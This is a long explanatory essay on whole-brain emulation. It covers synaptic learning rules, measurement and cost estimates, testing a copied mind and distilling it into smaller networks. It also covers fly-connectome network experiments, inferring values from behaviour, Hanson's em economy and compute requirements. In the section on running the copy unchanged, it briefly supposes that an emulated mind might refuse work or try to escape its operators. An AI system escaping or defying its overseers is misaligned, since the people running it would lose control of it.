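Spike-timing-dependent plasticity is one of the simplest rules for long-term change. It strengthens a synapse if the sending neuron fires shortly before the receiving one, and weakens it if the order is reversed. If Δt is the time of the receiving neuron's spike minus the time of the sending neuron's, the change in strength is

$$\Delta w=\begin{cases}A_+\,e^{-\Delta t/\tau} & \text{if }\Delta t>0\\[2pt]-A_-\,e^{\Delta t/\tau} & \text{if }\Delta t<0.\end{cases}$$

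Take a synapse with a strength of 0.5 mV, and let A₊ be 0.010 mV, A₋ be 0.012 mV and τ be 20 ms. These are illustrative values. If the sending neuron fires 10 ms before the receiving one,

$$\Delta w=0.010\times e^{-10/20}\approx 0.006\ \text{mV},$$

and the new strength is 0.506 mV. If it fires 10 ms after, the synapse weakens by about 0.007 mV, to 0.493 mV. A gap of 100 ms has almost no effect. Sixty pairings of the first kind would raise the strength to about 0.86 mV.

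A rule like this can run out of control when used alone. A stronger synapse makes the receiving neuron more likely to fire just after the sending one, which strengthens the synapse again. *Spike-based local synaptic plasticity* (2022) describes several remedies in early learning rules. One keeps the total strength of a neuron's synapses constant, so one synapse can grow only if others shrink. Another, which Oja proposed in 1982, adds a term for forgetting. Real neurons also have homeostatic processes, which push activity back towards its usual level. In some experiments, neurons grew new spines after drugs had blocked their activity for more than eight hours. In others they lost spines instead, so a modeller can't simply add a rule that less activity leads to more synapses.

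The rule also doesn't account for whether a change was worth making. Suppose Hallam tries a substitution and sees three seconds later that it simplifies her equation. By then, the 20 ms window has closed. Three-factor rules deal with this by temporarily marking each recently active synapse. A later signal, such as a release of dopamine, can turn the mark into a lasting change. *Synaptic motor adaptation* (2023) calls such rules a much more plausible account of learning in the brain than backpropagation, the standard training method for artificial networks.

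Another omission is the effect of a synapse's history on how easily it changes. *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity* (2024) explains that networks with simple, fixed rules tend to overwrite one task when they learn another. Hallam can learn Italian without forgetting number theory, probably in part because her brain protects synapses that matter for older memories. A copy without this protection might lose her mathematics as it learned new things.

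A synapse's position can matter too, because neighbouring synapses on the same branch of a neuron can affect one another. And spike timing can't fully explain learning if learning also depends on sleep, stress, hormones and the production of new proteins. The equation above doesn't account for how much Hallam has slept, for example.

### Why the rules are hard to measure

To find the right rule, researchers would ideally record everything about a synapse, let the animal learn, and record the synapse again. But electron microscopy and expansion microscopy both need dead tissue, so they can show each synapse only once.

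Two-photon microscopes can follow synapses in a living animal for hours or days. They typically show the spines of individual labelled neurons, but not which cells connect to those spines. Other labels show where synapses are, but not which neurons they belong to. The images also don't show most of the molecules that determine how a synapse will change next. *Synaptic clustering emerges from learning and supports covariance discrimination* (2026) states that the technology to see how the placement and pattern of connections change during learning does not yet exist.

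Researchers can compare the brains of trained and untrained animals instead. But any two mice have different wiring regardless of training, so a synapse in one brain usually has no exact counterpart in the other. Comparing enough mice could show that learning increases the number of synapses in some region, but not what happened at a particular synapse or why.

Measuring a synapse's strength twice might not be enough either. If it rose from 0.50 to 0.56 mV in an hour, ten pairings of the kind worked out above would explain the change, but so would twenty pairings followed by some weakening. The two explanations predict different strengths a week later, so researchers need to know which spikes occurred in between and to measure the strength at several times.

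### Growing neurons or simulating molecules

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* proposes building a large dataset of cause and effect in neurons. Each entry would give a neuron's type, its initial state, the input it received, and its state after a set time. One way to collect this data is to grow human neurons from stem cells in small wells, which takes one to three months. Researchers would then stimulate each neuron, fix it at a chosen moment, and measure its molecules under a microscope. Fixing kills the neuron, so measuring a later time point requires another neuron.

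The other way is to simulate the molecules inside a synapse. A simulation can record the position of every molecule at every step, so the memo assumes that one simulation might replace 10 to 100 laboratory measurements. But simulations are still very slow. The memo's main example, a 2025 simulation of one set of chemical reactions in a single spine, took about 2,400 hours of processor time to cover ten seconds of biology. Learning involves many more reactions and lasts for minutes or hours.

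| | One million measurements | One hundred million measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Cost with cultured neurons | About $100 million | $5–10 billion |
| Microscopes needed to finish in about a year | 60 | 6,000 |
| Cost with molecular simulation | $20 billion to $2 trillion | $2–200 trillion |

The simulation figures assume that someone adapts the software to run on graphics processors, and the last figure just multiplies the memo's cost per measurement. If each simulation replaces 10 to 100 measurements, the equivalent of a million measurements would cost between $200 million and $200 billion. These numbers are very rough. According to the memo, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote most of the appendices, which contain the detailed estimates.

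Nobody knows how many measurements would be enough. According to the memo, the human brain has between 100 and 1,000 types of neuron. If there are 1,000 types, a million measurements would allow 1,000 for each. Testing every combination of ten input patterns, ten chemical conditions and ten time points would use all 1,000, leaving no repeats to check for noise. A hundred million measurements would be enough to test each combination a hundred times, or to add two more factors with ten settings each. For comparison, researchers worked out the classic spike-timing curves from hundreds of recordings, but those curves don't cover most of these conditions.

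Cultured neurons may also be poor substitutes, because a cell that has spent three months in a dish, without a normal brain around it, might not follow the same rules as one that has been in Hallam's cortex for sixty years. Molecular simulation avoids this problem only if its builders know which molecules an adult synapse contains and how they react.

The company might not have to pay for all this itself. The memo argues that people differ mostly in their wiring, so the field could work out the learning rules once and reuse them. That seems plausible for the general form of the rules, though Hallam's genes would still affect the details. The company could grow neurons from her cells to measure some of those effects.

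### How much error the copy could tolerate

The brain's moment-to-moment signalling seems fairly robust, since some people who lose a large amount of brain tissue to injury or surgery can still speak and reason. The rules of learning seem more delicate. Benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, impair memory formation, and sleep loss interferes with retaining memories. Some antidepressants alter how people process emotion. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, also cite a common variant of the COMT gene that affects dopamine breakdown and is associated with better working memory.

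On this evidence, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* concludes that a copy with slightly wrong learning rules would probably be coherent but would come to differ from the original, rather like someone who has taken a drug for years. That may be right, but the comparison between tissue loss and drugs is imperfect. Sedatives change signalling as well as learning, so their effects don't show that learning is the more fragile of the two. Tissue loss is usually confined to one area, and the remaining neurons still follow the correct learning rules. Some recovery depends on those neurons rewiring themselves. An error in the copy's learning rules would affect every synapse of a given kind, as a drug does, and the copy would have no healthy tissue to compensate.

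The genetic evidence could support either side. Linssen and Koene report that hundreds of places in the genome are associated with intelligence test scores, each with a tiny effect. Evidently a human brain can work well with many slightly different versions of its molecules. But the brain of someone with an unusual variant developed with it, while Hallam's wiring would suddenly have to work with rules it didn't develop under.

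Small errors can also build up. Imagine a synapse whose strength rises by 10% a day from some events and falls by 10% from others, so that on balance it stays the same. If the copy's rule exaggerates the increases by just 5%, the synapse gains 0.5% a day. It would be less than 4% too strong after a week, but after a year

$$1.005^{365}\approx 6.2,$$

or more than six times its proper strength. Homeostatic processes would prevent this in a real brain, and might in the copy if the company had modelled them correctly. They wouldn't necessarily correct subtler errors, such as strengthening the wrong synapses while keeping the total constant.

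### Testing the copy over months

Linssen and Koene propose judging an emulation with a broad set of functional tests. Some would compare patterns of neural activity, including how often neurons fire and how closely they synchronise. Others would compare behaviour, using standard tests of memory, language, planning and attention, as well as questions about personal memories and tests of the person's professional skills. They define fidelity as the match between the copy's results and the original's, so a higher test score isn't always better, and a copy of Hallam should be dyslexic if she was.

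Linssen and Koene suggest giving the first set of tests immediately after the upload. Waking up as software could change anyone's goals and personality, and early testing would make it easier to separate these changes from mistakes in the model. For the company, the tests would be a good check on the scan and on signalling, but would reveal much less about learning. In the N-back task, a standard memory test, a person watches a series of letters and responds when the current one matches the letter a few places earlier. A frozen copy that could hold information for a few seconds might do well. A copy with the faulty synapse described above would be only 0.5% off after a day, an error that no behavioural test is likely to detect. They regard even a comprehensive set of tests as necessary but not sufficient.

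Longer tests would have to let the copy learn. While Hallam was alive, the company could have her study several unfamiliar subjects and test her after a day, a week and six months. The copy would later study different subjects of similar difficulty on the same schedule. The company could then compare how fast each learned, what each forgot and which mistakes each kept making. If the copy learned normally for a month and then began to lose older knowledge, a fault in its rules for protecting memories would be an obvious possible cause.

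But a normal learning curve wouldn't prove that the copy was developing as Hallam would have. She would have changed over those months too, and she is no longer there for comparison. Because of noise, she could also have developed in many different ways. The company could start twenty copies from the same saved state, give them identical lessons and measure how much they diverged. That would show how variable the model is, but not whether Hallam's own development would have fallen within that range.

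Animals would allow a better test of the rules in general. Researchers could take forty mice of an inbred strain, which are almost genetically identical, and scan twenty of them. The other twenty would spend three months learning to run mazes while emulations of the scanned mice did the same in a virtual world. If the two groups learned and forgot in similar ways, the rules would probably be about right for mice. The test couldn't show whether any one emulation had learned as its own mouse would have, because that mouse would have died when it was scanned.

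The company would therefore have to keep testing the copy for as long as it ran and save its state regularly. Linssen and Koene warn that running an emulation for a long time at too low a fidelity could damage it, and that the operator could be to blame. Restoring an earlier state would undo the damage, but the copy would lose everything it had learned since then. With the same faulty rules, it would probably drift again.

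## What an AI designer could take from a copied mind

If the copy passes its tests and keeps working, how much of Hallam the company needs will depend on what it plans to build, because much of what lets her do mathematics isn't specific to her.

Nearly everyone has the same overall brain layout, cell types and learning rules as Hallam, and the same innate drives, such as hunger, curiosity and the wish for company. Her fine wiring is her own, as are the memories and skills it stores. The line between what is shared and what is hers isn't sharp, since her fascination with primes grew out of a curiosity that most toddlers have.

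An AI designer might seem to need mainly the shared features, because they let a brain learn number theory and take much less information to describe than Hallam's wiring does. If so, nobody has to copy Hallam or any other particular person. One brain would even be a poor place to look for them. If Hallam's copy had unusually dense connections between two regions, the company would have to examine other brains to find out whether that was typical of humans, typical of mathematicians or unique to her. Researchers can measure shared features in many people and animals, often from small pieces of tissue.

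But a program with only the shared features would be like a newborn, close to Turing's child machine, and someone would have to bring it up. The company would avoid scanning Hallam but would have to repeat her education, which took about thirty years. So the claim holds for a designer who wants a better way for machines to learn, but not for one who wants a working number theorist soon, because the results of those thirty years are in Hallam's personal wiring.

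### Running the copy unchanged

The company could put the copy to work without understanding how Hallam thinks. It would only need to know how to keep the model healthy, which probably means giving it sleep, a bearable virtual environment and some way to read and write.

In return it would get a mathematician of Hallam's ability and no better, though it could run several of her if it could afford to. How much that helps depends on why she fails. Suppose she has a 30% chance of solving a certain problem in a month, and luck decides which idea comes to her first. The chance that at least one of ten independent copies succeeds is

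$$1-0.7^{10}\approx 97\%.$$

If a mathematician fails to solve a problem because it needs a technique she has always distrusted, ten copies of her will distrust it too, and running more copies won't help much. Ten different mathematicians would be less likely to share a blind spot.

The copy could also refuse to work, since it would share Hallam's views on working without pay or holidays. *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, an essay that proposes copying people as a way to make AI safe, concedes that an emulation might try to escape if its original forced it to work constantly without pay.

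### Training a smaller network on the copy

An emulation would be expensive to run, so the company might use it as the teacher in distillation and keep only the student. Unlike Hallam's notebooks, the emulation could answer any new question the student had difficulty with. The company could also train the student on the emulation's internal activity, from which a student can learn much faster than from behaviour.

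A combination lock shows why. If a lock has three dials with ten digits each and the only feedback is whether it opens, finding the combination can take up to 1,000 tries. If each dial clicks at its correct digit, it takes at most 30. Hallam's final answer, like the lock opening, shows whether a whole chain of thought succeeded but not which step went wrong. Her copy's activity would give the student feedback on the steps, such as which lemma came to mind first and when she began to doubt it. The advantage would be smaller in practice, since a student that is partly right often gives a partly right answer.

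The company would first have to understand which neural activity matters. A student that had to match all 86 billion neurons would be another emulation and save nothing. If the company chose the wrong small fraction, the student might learn how Hallam's brain controls her breathing but not how it does mathematics.

*Alignment as uploading with more steps* gives a further reason to use brain activity. Training usually scores an imitator on the probability it gave to what the person did. Calculating that probability can take more computation than behaving like the person, because it may require running a model of her many times and counting the results. An imitator trained this way might therefore have to become more capable than the person, and might stop resembling her on new problems. Recent brain activity narrows down what she will do, which makes the prediction easier. With an emulation,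 the company could also fix the random noise so that each starting state led to only one answer.

If the student always sees activity from just before Hallam speaks, it can learn merely to read off a decision she has already made. The essay suggests using activity from progressively longer before she speaks as training goes on, so that the student has to do more of the thinking itself. It also advises against starting from a large language model, because the student might then start out more capable than the person.

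Even a good student would probably reproduce only a few seconds of Hallam at a time. Her connections hardly change in five seconds, so the student can learn a fixed relation between her present state, what she sees and hears, and what she does next. Examples are plentiful too. A copy running at normal speed for 30 days would supply

$$\frac{30\times 86{,}400}{5}=518{,}400$$

examples of five seconds each, but only one example of a month's development. To get as many of those, the company would need 518,400 copies running for a month.

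Each month would also be harder to learn from. What Hallam understands on day 30 depends partly on synapses that changed on day 2, so an engineer who found a mistake at the end would have to trace its cause through four weeks of activity. A student that misunderstood one chapter would also learn differently from the next. With short examples, the engineer can instead reset the student to the correct state every five seconds.

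Distillation is therefore more likely to preserve how Hallam thinks now than how her thinking would develop. The company could add an ordinary machine learning method to let the student model keep learning, but nothing would make it learn the way she does.

### Building something else from the brain's principles

A designer who wants to use a principle of the brain in a different machine needs the most understanding, because copying a circuit doesn't explain why it works. An emulation would be very useful for finding such principles, since a researcher could silence some of Hallam's neurons, rerun the same afternoon, and then restore them. Once the principle was clear, the designer would no longer need the copy. Mineault compares the repeating wiring behind a fly's compound eye to a convolutional network, a standard design that applies the same small filter to every part of an image. An engineer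 who understands that principle can build the network without copying the fly's brain.

Several experiments from 2026 use a fly's wiring map as the layout of an artificial network without first understanding how the wiring works, then use training to set whatever the map doesn't specify. As with the video games, a good score alone can't show that the fly's wiring helped, so researchers need to train a shuffled network in the same way and compare the two. The usual method, a degree-preserving shuffle, picks two connections, say A to B and C to D, and replaces them with A to D and C to B. After enough swaps, each neuron has as many inputs and outputs as before but almost none of its original partners.

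In *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks*, Cho, Kang and Kim (2026) built networks from the 25.6 million connections in the male fly's nervous system and used training to set the strength of each one. One network learned to add whole numbers with sums up to 100. Another, with a vocabulary of 100 words, learned to match sentences to artificial sensations in a fly's legs, such as strong pressure on one leg followed by weak movement of another.

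*Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) kept the connection strengths from the wiring map fixed and trained other parts of the network to move a simulated fly's body. *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (Dhiman, 2026) used the fly vision model of Lappalainen and colleagues to detect the direction of moving edges. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (Yad and Nabila, 2026) describes an earlier experiment that trained the fly's compass circuit to remember which way the fly was facing.

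*From the Drosophila Visual Connectome to General-Purpose Computer Vision* (Li, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2026) borrows only general features of the fly's visual system, such as separate channels for brightening and darkening. It compares the resulting design with ResNet18, an ordinary image network, on ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 categories.

| Experiment and task | Fly design | Degree-preserving shuffles | Another comparison |
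|---|---|---|---|
| Cho and colleagues: new additions | 92.8% correct | 67.9% | 0.5% for always giving the same answer |
| Cho and colleagues: matching sentences to sensations | 61.6% correct | 44.2% | 16.7% for guessing |
| Jin and colleagues: angle error in sharp turns | 8.3° | 13.6° | 13.9° for an ordinary network |
| Dhiman: motion error after five training steps | 0.516 | 0.517 | A fully random network did equally well |
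| Yad and Nabila: error in remembered heading | 1.7° | 24 of 30 did worse | 29 of 30 random networks did worse |
| Li and colleagues: ImageNet photographs | 66.3% correct | None reported | 69.3% for ResNet18 |

The strongest evidence for the fly's wiring comes from Cho and colleagues, who also compared it with 20 independent shuffles on the sentence task and found that it beat every one. The absolute scores are modest, and the network still gets some additions wrong. An unstructured network with about as many adjustable strengths scored only 8.7% on the sentences, which is below chance, so it had probably failed to learn the task and makes a poor baseline. The real wiring's advantage may come simply from its two-way connections. About 30% of the fly's connections have a partner running the other way, compared with about 0.5% in the shuffled networks. If a random network with 30% two-way connections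 did as well, the company would have a design rule it could use without copying the fly's wiring.

Jin and colleagues gave the synapse counts from the map to the fly's network but not to the shuffled one, which seems unfair, but they report that the real wiring still performed better when the counts were left out. Their network also treats glutamate as excitatory, the assumption that disrupted Shiu and colleagues' model of feeding. Training evidently compensated for this, so a network can benefit from a brain's wiring without working as the brain does.

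Dhiman's results show how the choice of starting settings can create an apparent advantage. After five training steps, the real wiring had an error of 0.514, against 0.698 for random wiring. But both networks had started with settings already trained on the real wiring, and the difference vanished when they started from the same random settings. Dhiman stopped after ten steps, so the real wiring could still have helped later. The degree-preserving shuffle was also mild, with about one swap for every six connections. That would leave roughly 70% of the connections in place, compared with only 0.6% in Cho and colleagues' shuffle. The fully random network doesn't have that problem, and it did just as well as the real wiring.

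The compass circuit's real wiring beat 24 of 30 shuffled versions, which isn't enough to rule out chance. All 30 shuffles did better than the real wiring when the network had to update its heading as the fly turned and the turning signal reached all the relevant cells equally.

Shuffling can also give the control an unfair advantage. In *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison* (2026), Park reports that randomised wiring outperformed a compressed fly connectome when both evolved over many generations. The shuffling had created shortcuts that sent about a tenth of the smell neurons' output straight to groups that command movement. The result changed when Park kept the connections at both ends and shuffled only those between them.

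*A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) uses each control to test a different claim. If the fly's real wiring beats shuffled versions that keep each neuron's number of connections, then the placement of those connections matters. If it also beats shuffles that keep the number of connections between each pair of cell types, then placement matters even within those types. When a shuffled network does as well as the real one, an AI designer can conclude that whatever the shuffle preserved was enough for the task and the rest of the map is unnecessary for it.

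A brain's wiring may be of little use to an engineer even if it outperforms a shuffled version. *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system* (2026) reports that the fly's wiring outperforms other networks that economise on wiring at visual tasks. A brain has to economise because fibres take up space and use energy, but a program usually doesn't.

Li and colleagues see small size as the main attraction of their network, which has 3.7 million parameters compared with ResNet18's 11.7 million. But their network does about four times as much arithmetic per image as ResNet18, and without a scrambled version of the design for comparison, nobody can credit the smaller size to the fly. They propose testing the components separately as a next step.

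The result of even a careful comparison can depend on the choice of settings. Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, modelled the mushroom body, where flies learn which smells to expect with reward or punishment. The real wiring retained what it learned better than one kind of shuffled wiring, by 9 percentage points, even when Liu tuned the two separately. When Liu allowed only settings consistent with measurements from living flies, the real wiring did worse than the shuffled wiring by 9 points. At the most realistic setting, the real wiring failed to learn at all, so something is probably wrong with the model.

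Unlike a biologist, an engineer doesn't have to accept the realistic settings and can compare the best version of each wiring. Liu also found that, under every method, separate signals for reward and punishment improved learning and the compass needed its ring-shaped layout to hold a heading. An engineer could use both principles without a map of any particular fly. But the second seems to depend on how much training is allowed to change, because Yad and Nabila's shuffled networks learned to hold a heading by other means.

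All these experiments concern wiring that is largely the same from fly to fly. None transferred anything a fly had learned. A similar experiment with Hallam's wiring would have to keep her synaptic strengths to preserve her mathematics.

### Making the copy more capable

The company might instead start from the working copy and improve it. Running it faster is the simplest change and requires no new understanding of the brain. To let Hallam hold fourteen items in mind instead of seven, the company would have to know what sets the limit, which nobody yet knows. Extra neurons might help, but the rest of her brain developed without them and might not use them well.

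With saved states, the company could proceed by trial and error. Suppose it makes a different small change to each of 1,000 copies and gives them all the same mathematics test. If luck typically moves a score by 5 points, the best copy will score about 16 points above the average even if none of the changes has any effect. A second test with new problems would show that the lead was luck. Catching a change that helps for a week but damages her memory over a year would take far longer.

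A more cautious approach is to leave the copied brain unchanged and give the copy tools. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* suggests that a copy could safely write its own software if it understood why the software worked. But according to the essay, tools would probably not be enough for copies to compete with AI systems trained in the usual way, which are likely to gain much more from added computing power.

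### Whether the copy would keep Hallam's values

People often worry that advanced AI will pursue goals its makers didn't intend. A faithful copy seems to avoid this problem, because whatever in Hallam's brain makes her honest, or fond of her students, would be in the copy too. Nobody would have to write her values down or even know what they are.

*Alignment as uploading with more steps* uses a faster copy of a person's brain as proof that a more capable mind can share a less capable one's values. The copy would normally care at least a little about the original, and the author thinks that for some people the agreement could be nearly perfect. The author also suspects that there is no other practical way to build a smarter agent with a given person's values. One objection is that parents care about their children without being copies of them. The reply is that parents also shape their children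 to share their values, and rely on detailed mental models of them.

The essay also proposes approximating a copy without a scan, by training an imitator on a person's behaviour and brain activity. A serious obstacle, which the author acknowledges, is that the training data must include everything outside the person that affects what she does, so that the imitator has to predict only her. Suppose Hallam opens a letter from a rival and changes her plans. If the data don't include the letter, the imitator can predict her reaction only by guessing what the rival wrote. It then has to model the rival too, and perhaps much of the world, so it is no longer just a copy of Hallam. Avoiding this would require a very carefully controlled environment, and the author doesn't know how difficult that would be. An emulation built from a scan doesn't have this problem, because it copies the causes inside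 her head.

Even a perfect copy would have Hallam's values, not the company's. The essay is mostly about how an emulation would treat its original, but Hallam had to die before the company could scan her, so her copy would have no original to protect. It would owe the company about as much loyalty as she did. Some of her values also refer to herself, such as wanting to prove the theorem herself and to see her daughter again, and it isn't obvious what these would mean if there were ten of her.

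Her values also developed in a human life, and the copy's life would be very different. At 10,000 times normal speed, a day for her colleagues would be about 27 years for the copy, and a reply that took them a minute would reach the copy after a week. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* accepts that this could drive an emulation insane, but predicts that any competent operator would avoid it. Even at ten times normal speed, five years would be fifty for the copy, spent mostly with other copies, and people's values often change over fifty years. The essay predicts that an emulation will drift away from its original unless it keeps studying her, which this copy can't do because she is dead.

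Power might change her too. Hallam has always lived among people who could refuse her requests, so her good behaviour so far is limited evidence of how she would act if a thousand copies of her ran the company's computers. Powerful people sometimes behave badly, but that may be partly because people who seek power are already different from others before they get it.

Modifying the copy is probably the most direct threat to its values, because the brain doesn't keep motives and abilities in separate places. Dopamine, for example, affects both what people want and what they learn. Drugs that imitate it relieve Parkinson's symptoms but cause compulsive gambling in some patients. A change that made Hallam learn faster might similarly alter what she cared about, and she might not notice, or might approve of the change afterwards.

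### Why values are hard to move into another design

The company may want to extract Hallam's values from the copy and give them to a faster or more capable machine. To do that, it must separate what she wants from the mistakes she makes in pursuing it. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that even complete knowledge of her behaviour wouldn't be enough to separate the two.

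They describe a person by a reward function R, which says how much she values each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns those values into behaviour. The planner includes all her biases and errors. If π is her behaviour in every possible situation, then

$$p(R)=\pi.$$

An observer can know π perfectly and still not know p or R. Suppose Hallam chooses every morning between working on her theorem and answering letters, and always answers letters.

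| Explanation | Value of theorem | Value of letters | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| She prefers letters | 0 | 1 | She takes the more valuable option |
| She prefers the theorem but procrastinates | 1 | 0 | She takes the easier option |
| She dislikes letters and is perverse | 0 | −1 | She takes the less valuable option |
| She doesn't care | 0 | 0 | She follows a habit |

All of these explanations predict letters every morning, so watching her for another year wouldn't show which is right. Asking her wouldn't settle it either. If she says she would rather be working on the theorem, that is more behaviour, and to take it at face value the observer has to assume that she knows what she wants and is telling the truth.

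Scientists often choose the simplest explanation that fits the data, but here that can favour the wrong one. Given a full description of what Hallam does, a very short addition produces the theory that she values exactly what she does and never makes a mistake. The theory that she procrastinates needs extra detail about when she does so and how badly. Simplicity also can't rule out the opposite of the correct explanation. If −p is the planner that treats every value as its negative, then

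$$(-p)(-R)=p(R)=\pi,$$

and the two explanations differ in length by little more than two minus signs.

Whatever a machine does on Hallam's behalf, there is some reward function compatible with her behaviour under which the loss is at least half the worst possible loss. Mindermann and Armstrong don't conclude that inferring a person's motives from behaviour is hopeless, since people do it all the time and often agree. They argue that people can do this because they share assumptions about what is worth wanting and what counts as a mistake, and that a machine would need some of those assumptions too. Their argument that a sensible account of a person is more complicated than the misleading ones is partly informal, and it depends on using a reasonable programming language to measure complexity.

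The proof covers behaviour, but the company could also examine the inside of Hallam's brain, which should help. If one circuit responded to the value of a task and another triggered her habit of opening letters, the company could reject the theory that she is perverse. But it would still have to decide which circuits express her values. The pull she feels towards the letters might be a bad habit, or she might care about her correspondents more than she admits. Choosing between these takes a kind of judgement that Mindermann and Armstrong say observation can't supply.

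Running the copy unchanged avoids this decision, because her values and her mistakes stay together and limit each other much as they did in life. A new machine would not have that protection. If the company mistook her procrastination for a value, the machine might answer letters instead of proving the theorem. The company could instead ask the copy to judge the new machine's plans before the machine acts on them. Hallam might still judge badly, especially if the plans were too complicated for her to follow, but nobody would have to extract her values first.

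## What the first working copy could do and what it would cost to run

An unmodified copy would start with everything Hallam knew when she died. It could read English, state her half-finished lemma and say which graduate student to trust with a long calculation. Nobody would have to train it from scratch, because it would keep what she had learned from her parents, teachers and colleagues over about sixty years. In this sense a copied mind is an advanced starting point. What follows assumes that the copy can also learn.

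It would start with her limits too, knowing as little chemistry as she did and nothing published since her death.

Getting her thoughts onto a page is probably one of the easier problems. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a trial in which three people with quadriplegia received Neuralink brain implants with 1,024 electrodes each. Users have controlled a cursor at up to 8 bits a second, close to a fast typist's 10. The company running the copy could read every one of its neurons. It is less clear how much of a body the copy needs. Some researchers argue that skills depend on the exact limbs that learned them, and that mood depends on the body's hormones. Others reply that people lose limbs and organs without losing their memories or personalities. In a generic virtual body, the copy would presumably keep more of Hallam's ability in number theory than of her ability at the piano.

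### Copying, pausing and restoring

A second Hallam would take hours to make instead of sixty years. The 2026 memo that estimated how long a frozen copy might behave plausibly also estimates that the running state of a copy that can learn would take up 3 to 5 petabytes. Sending 5 petabytes over a link that carries a terabit a second would take about 11 hours.

Pausing her would be cheap as well. Storing 5 petabytes would cost $100,000 a month at the memo's cloud storage price of $20 per terabyte a month, which is less than the cost of running her for three hours. The company could save her on a Monday morning, when she was rested and had the whole problem in mind, and start from that state whenever it had a question.

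Two copies couldn't merge after working separately. If one spent a month on analytic methods and the other on algebraic ones, different synapses would have changed in each, and nobody knows how to combine the changes. The copies would have to explain their results to each other.

### The economy in *The Age of Em*

The economist Robin Hanson worked out where copying might lead in *The Age of Em* (2016). He assumes that people learn to run scanned brains, which he calls ems, before anyone builds artificial general intelligence. The scenario doesn't require an em to be cleverer than the person it came from.

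Building a factory takes a year or two, but raising and training a skilled worker takes more than twenty. With ems, a firm that needs another engineer can copy one. As long as an em earns more than it costs to run, someone has a reason to make another, and the growing supply pushes wages down towards the running cost. Hanson therefore expects em wages to fall to near subsistence and ems to soon outnumber biological humans. He expects most ems to be short-lived copies made for a single task, like the Monday-morning Hallam, and humans to retire and live on their investments.

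A typical em in the book thinks about a thousand times faster than a person, and the economy might double every month, which would make it about 4,000 times larger in a year. The whole era might last a year or two, which would feel like one or two thousand years to a typical em.

Bryan Caplan, another economist, called the monthly doubling the book's "single craziest claim". He also argued that employers would copy the most docile people they could find. Hanson rejected both criticisms. More fundamentally, copying drives down wages only if an hour of an em's work costs less than an hour of a person's, which depends on the hardware.

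### How many operations a second

Zanichelli and colleagues base one of their estimates on a moderately detailed model. Each neuron has five compartments, so its branches can respond separately from its cell body, and each synapse tires and recovers with use but does not learn. The program updates everything 10,000 times per simulated second. In the data released with their report, a neuron then needs 3.45 million operations a second and a synapse 80,000. For a whole human brain,

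$$(8.6\times10^{10})(3.45\times10^{6})+(1.7\times10^{14})(8\times10^{4})\approx1.4\times10^{19}.$$

The synapses account for 98% of the total. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, does about 6.7 × 10¹³ ordinary operations a second, so the copy would need

$$\frac{1.4\times10^{19}}{6.7\times10^{13}}\approx 209{,}000\ \text{chips}.$$

The H100's advertised speed is some fifteen times higher, but it depends on circuits that multiply dense tables of numbers, and a brain's wiring is too sparse and irregular for a model of it to use them. Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 H100s belonging to the AI company xAI, has a theoretical peak of more than 10²⁰ operations a second. That is seven times the speed the copy needs, but Colossus reaches less than half the needed speed when only the operations a brain model can use are counted.

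Moving the data is harder still. If each synapse takes up 16 bytes and the program reads all of them 10,000 times a second, the chips must move 2.7 × 10¹⁹ bytes a second. An H100 moves about 3 × 10¹² bytes a second, so this would take 9 million H100s, or perhaps a tenth as many if the program carefully reuses data already on the chip.

Nearly all of this work is unnecessary, because a typical neuron fires only about once a second and its synapses don't need updating between spikes. An event-driven program updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, calculating in one step how far it has recovered since the last one. That takes about 100 operations per spike, so each synapse needs about 100 operations a second instead of 80,000. The neurons still need updating at every step, so the total falls only about 44-fold, to 3.2 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, or roughly 4,800 H100s. Learning and practical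 overheads would add to this. Zanichelli and colleagues also warn that the method reduces computation less in dense networks with a lot of spiking, and that few brain simulators on these chips support it yet.

### Why the estimates are so far apart

Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap estimated that a copy would need between 10¹⁵ and 10³⁰ operations a second. The top of that range would require almost two million H100s for every person alive. Joe Carlsmith's 2020 report on the computing power of the brain gives a central estimate of 10¹⁵, which a single H100 could reach at its advertised speed. The detailed emulation needs 14,000 times as much.

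Carlsmith asked how much computing would be enough to do what a brain does by any method. The answer can be so low because, if each of 1.7 × 10¹⁴ synapses receives one spike a second and passing on a spike takes about six operations, the total is roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. An emulation has to work the way the brain does, so it has to simulate every process that might matter. Updating synapses on a fixed schedule multiplies the computing required by thousands, and following individual molecules multiplies it by many billions more. Nobody knows which of these processes Hallam's mathematics depends on.

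Even a correct total reveals little about what the machine can do. In *Joe Carlsmith with a really detailed report on computational upper bounds*, a forum discussion of the report, a commenter points out that a human-sized brain at normal speed and a hamster's at a thousand times normal speed need similar numbers of operations, but the hamster's brain still couldn't prove theorems.

*How Much Compute is Needed to Run a Human Brain Emulation?* (Andregg, 2023) suggests that the compute requirement may be easier to meet than people assume if a circuit-level simulation is enough, though it describes the connections between chips as a significant difficulty. If Andregg is right about the level of detail, arithmetic should be a minor part of the company's costs.

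### Fitting her into memory

With an event-driven program, the number of chips depends mostly on memory, because every synapse must be quickly accessible even when idle. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so storing 3 to 5 petabytes would take 37,500 to 62,500 of them. Yet the memo concludes that an emulation needs only 10,000 to 40,000.

The difference comes from compression. Storing much of the synapse data at half precision brings 5 petabytes down to about 3.5. Deleting the weakest synapses then leaves 2 petabytes in the memo's central case and 1 in its optimistic case. The memo also rounds the number of chips down each time. Newer chips also have more memory. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, for example, has 288 gigabytes.

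| What the company stores | Memory | 80 GB chips | 288 GB chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every synapse, full precision | 5 PB | 62,500 | 17,400 |
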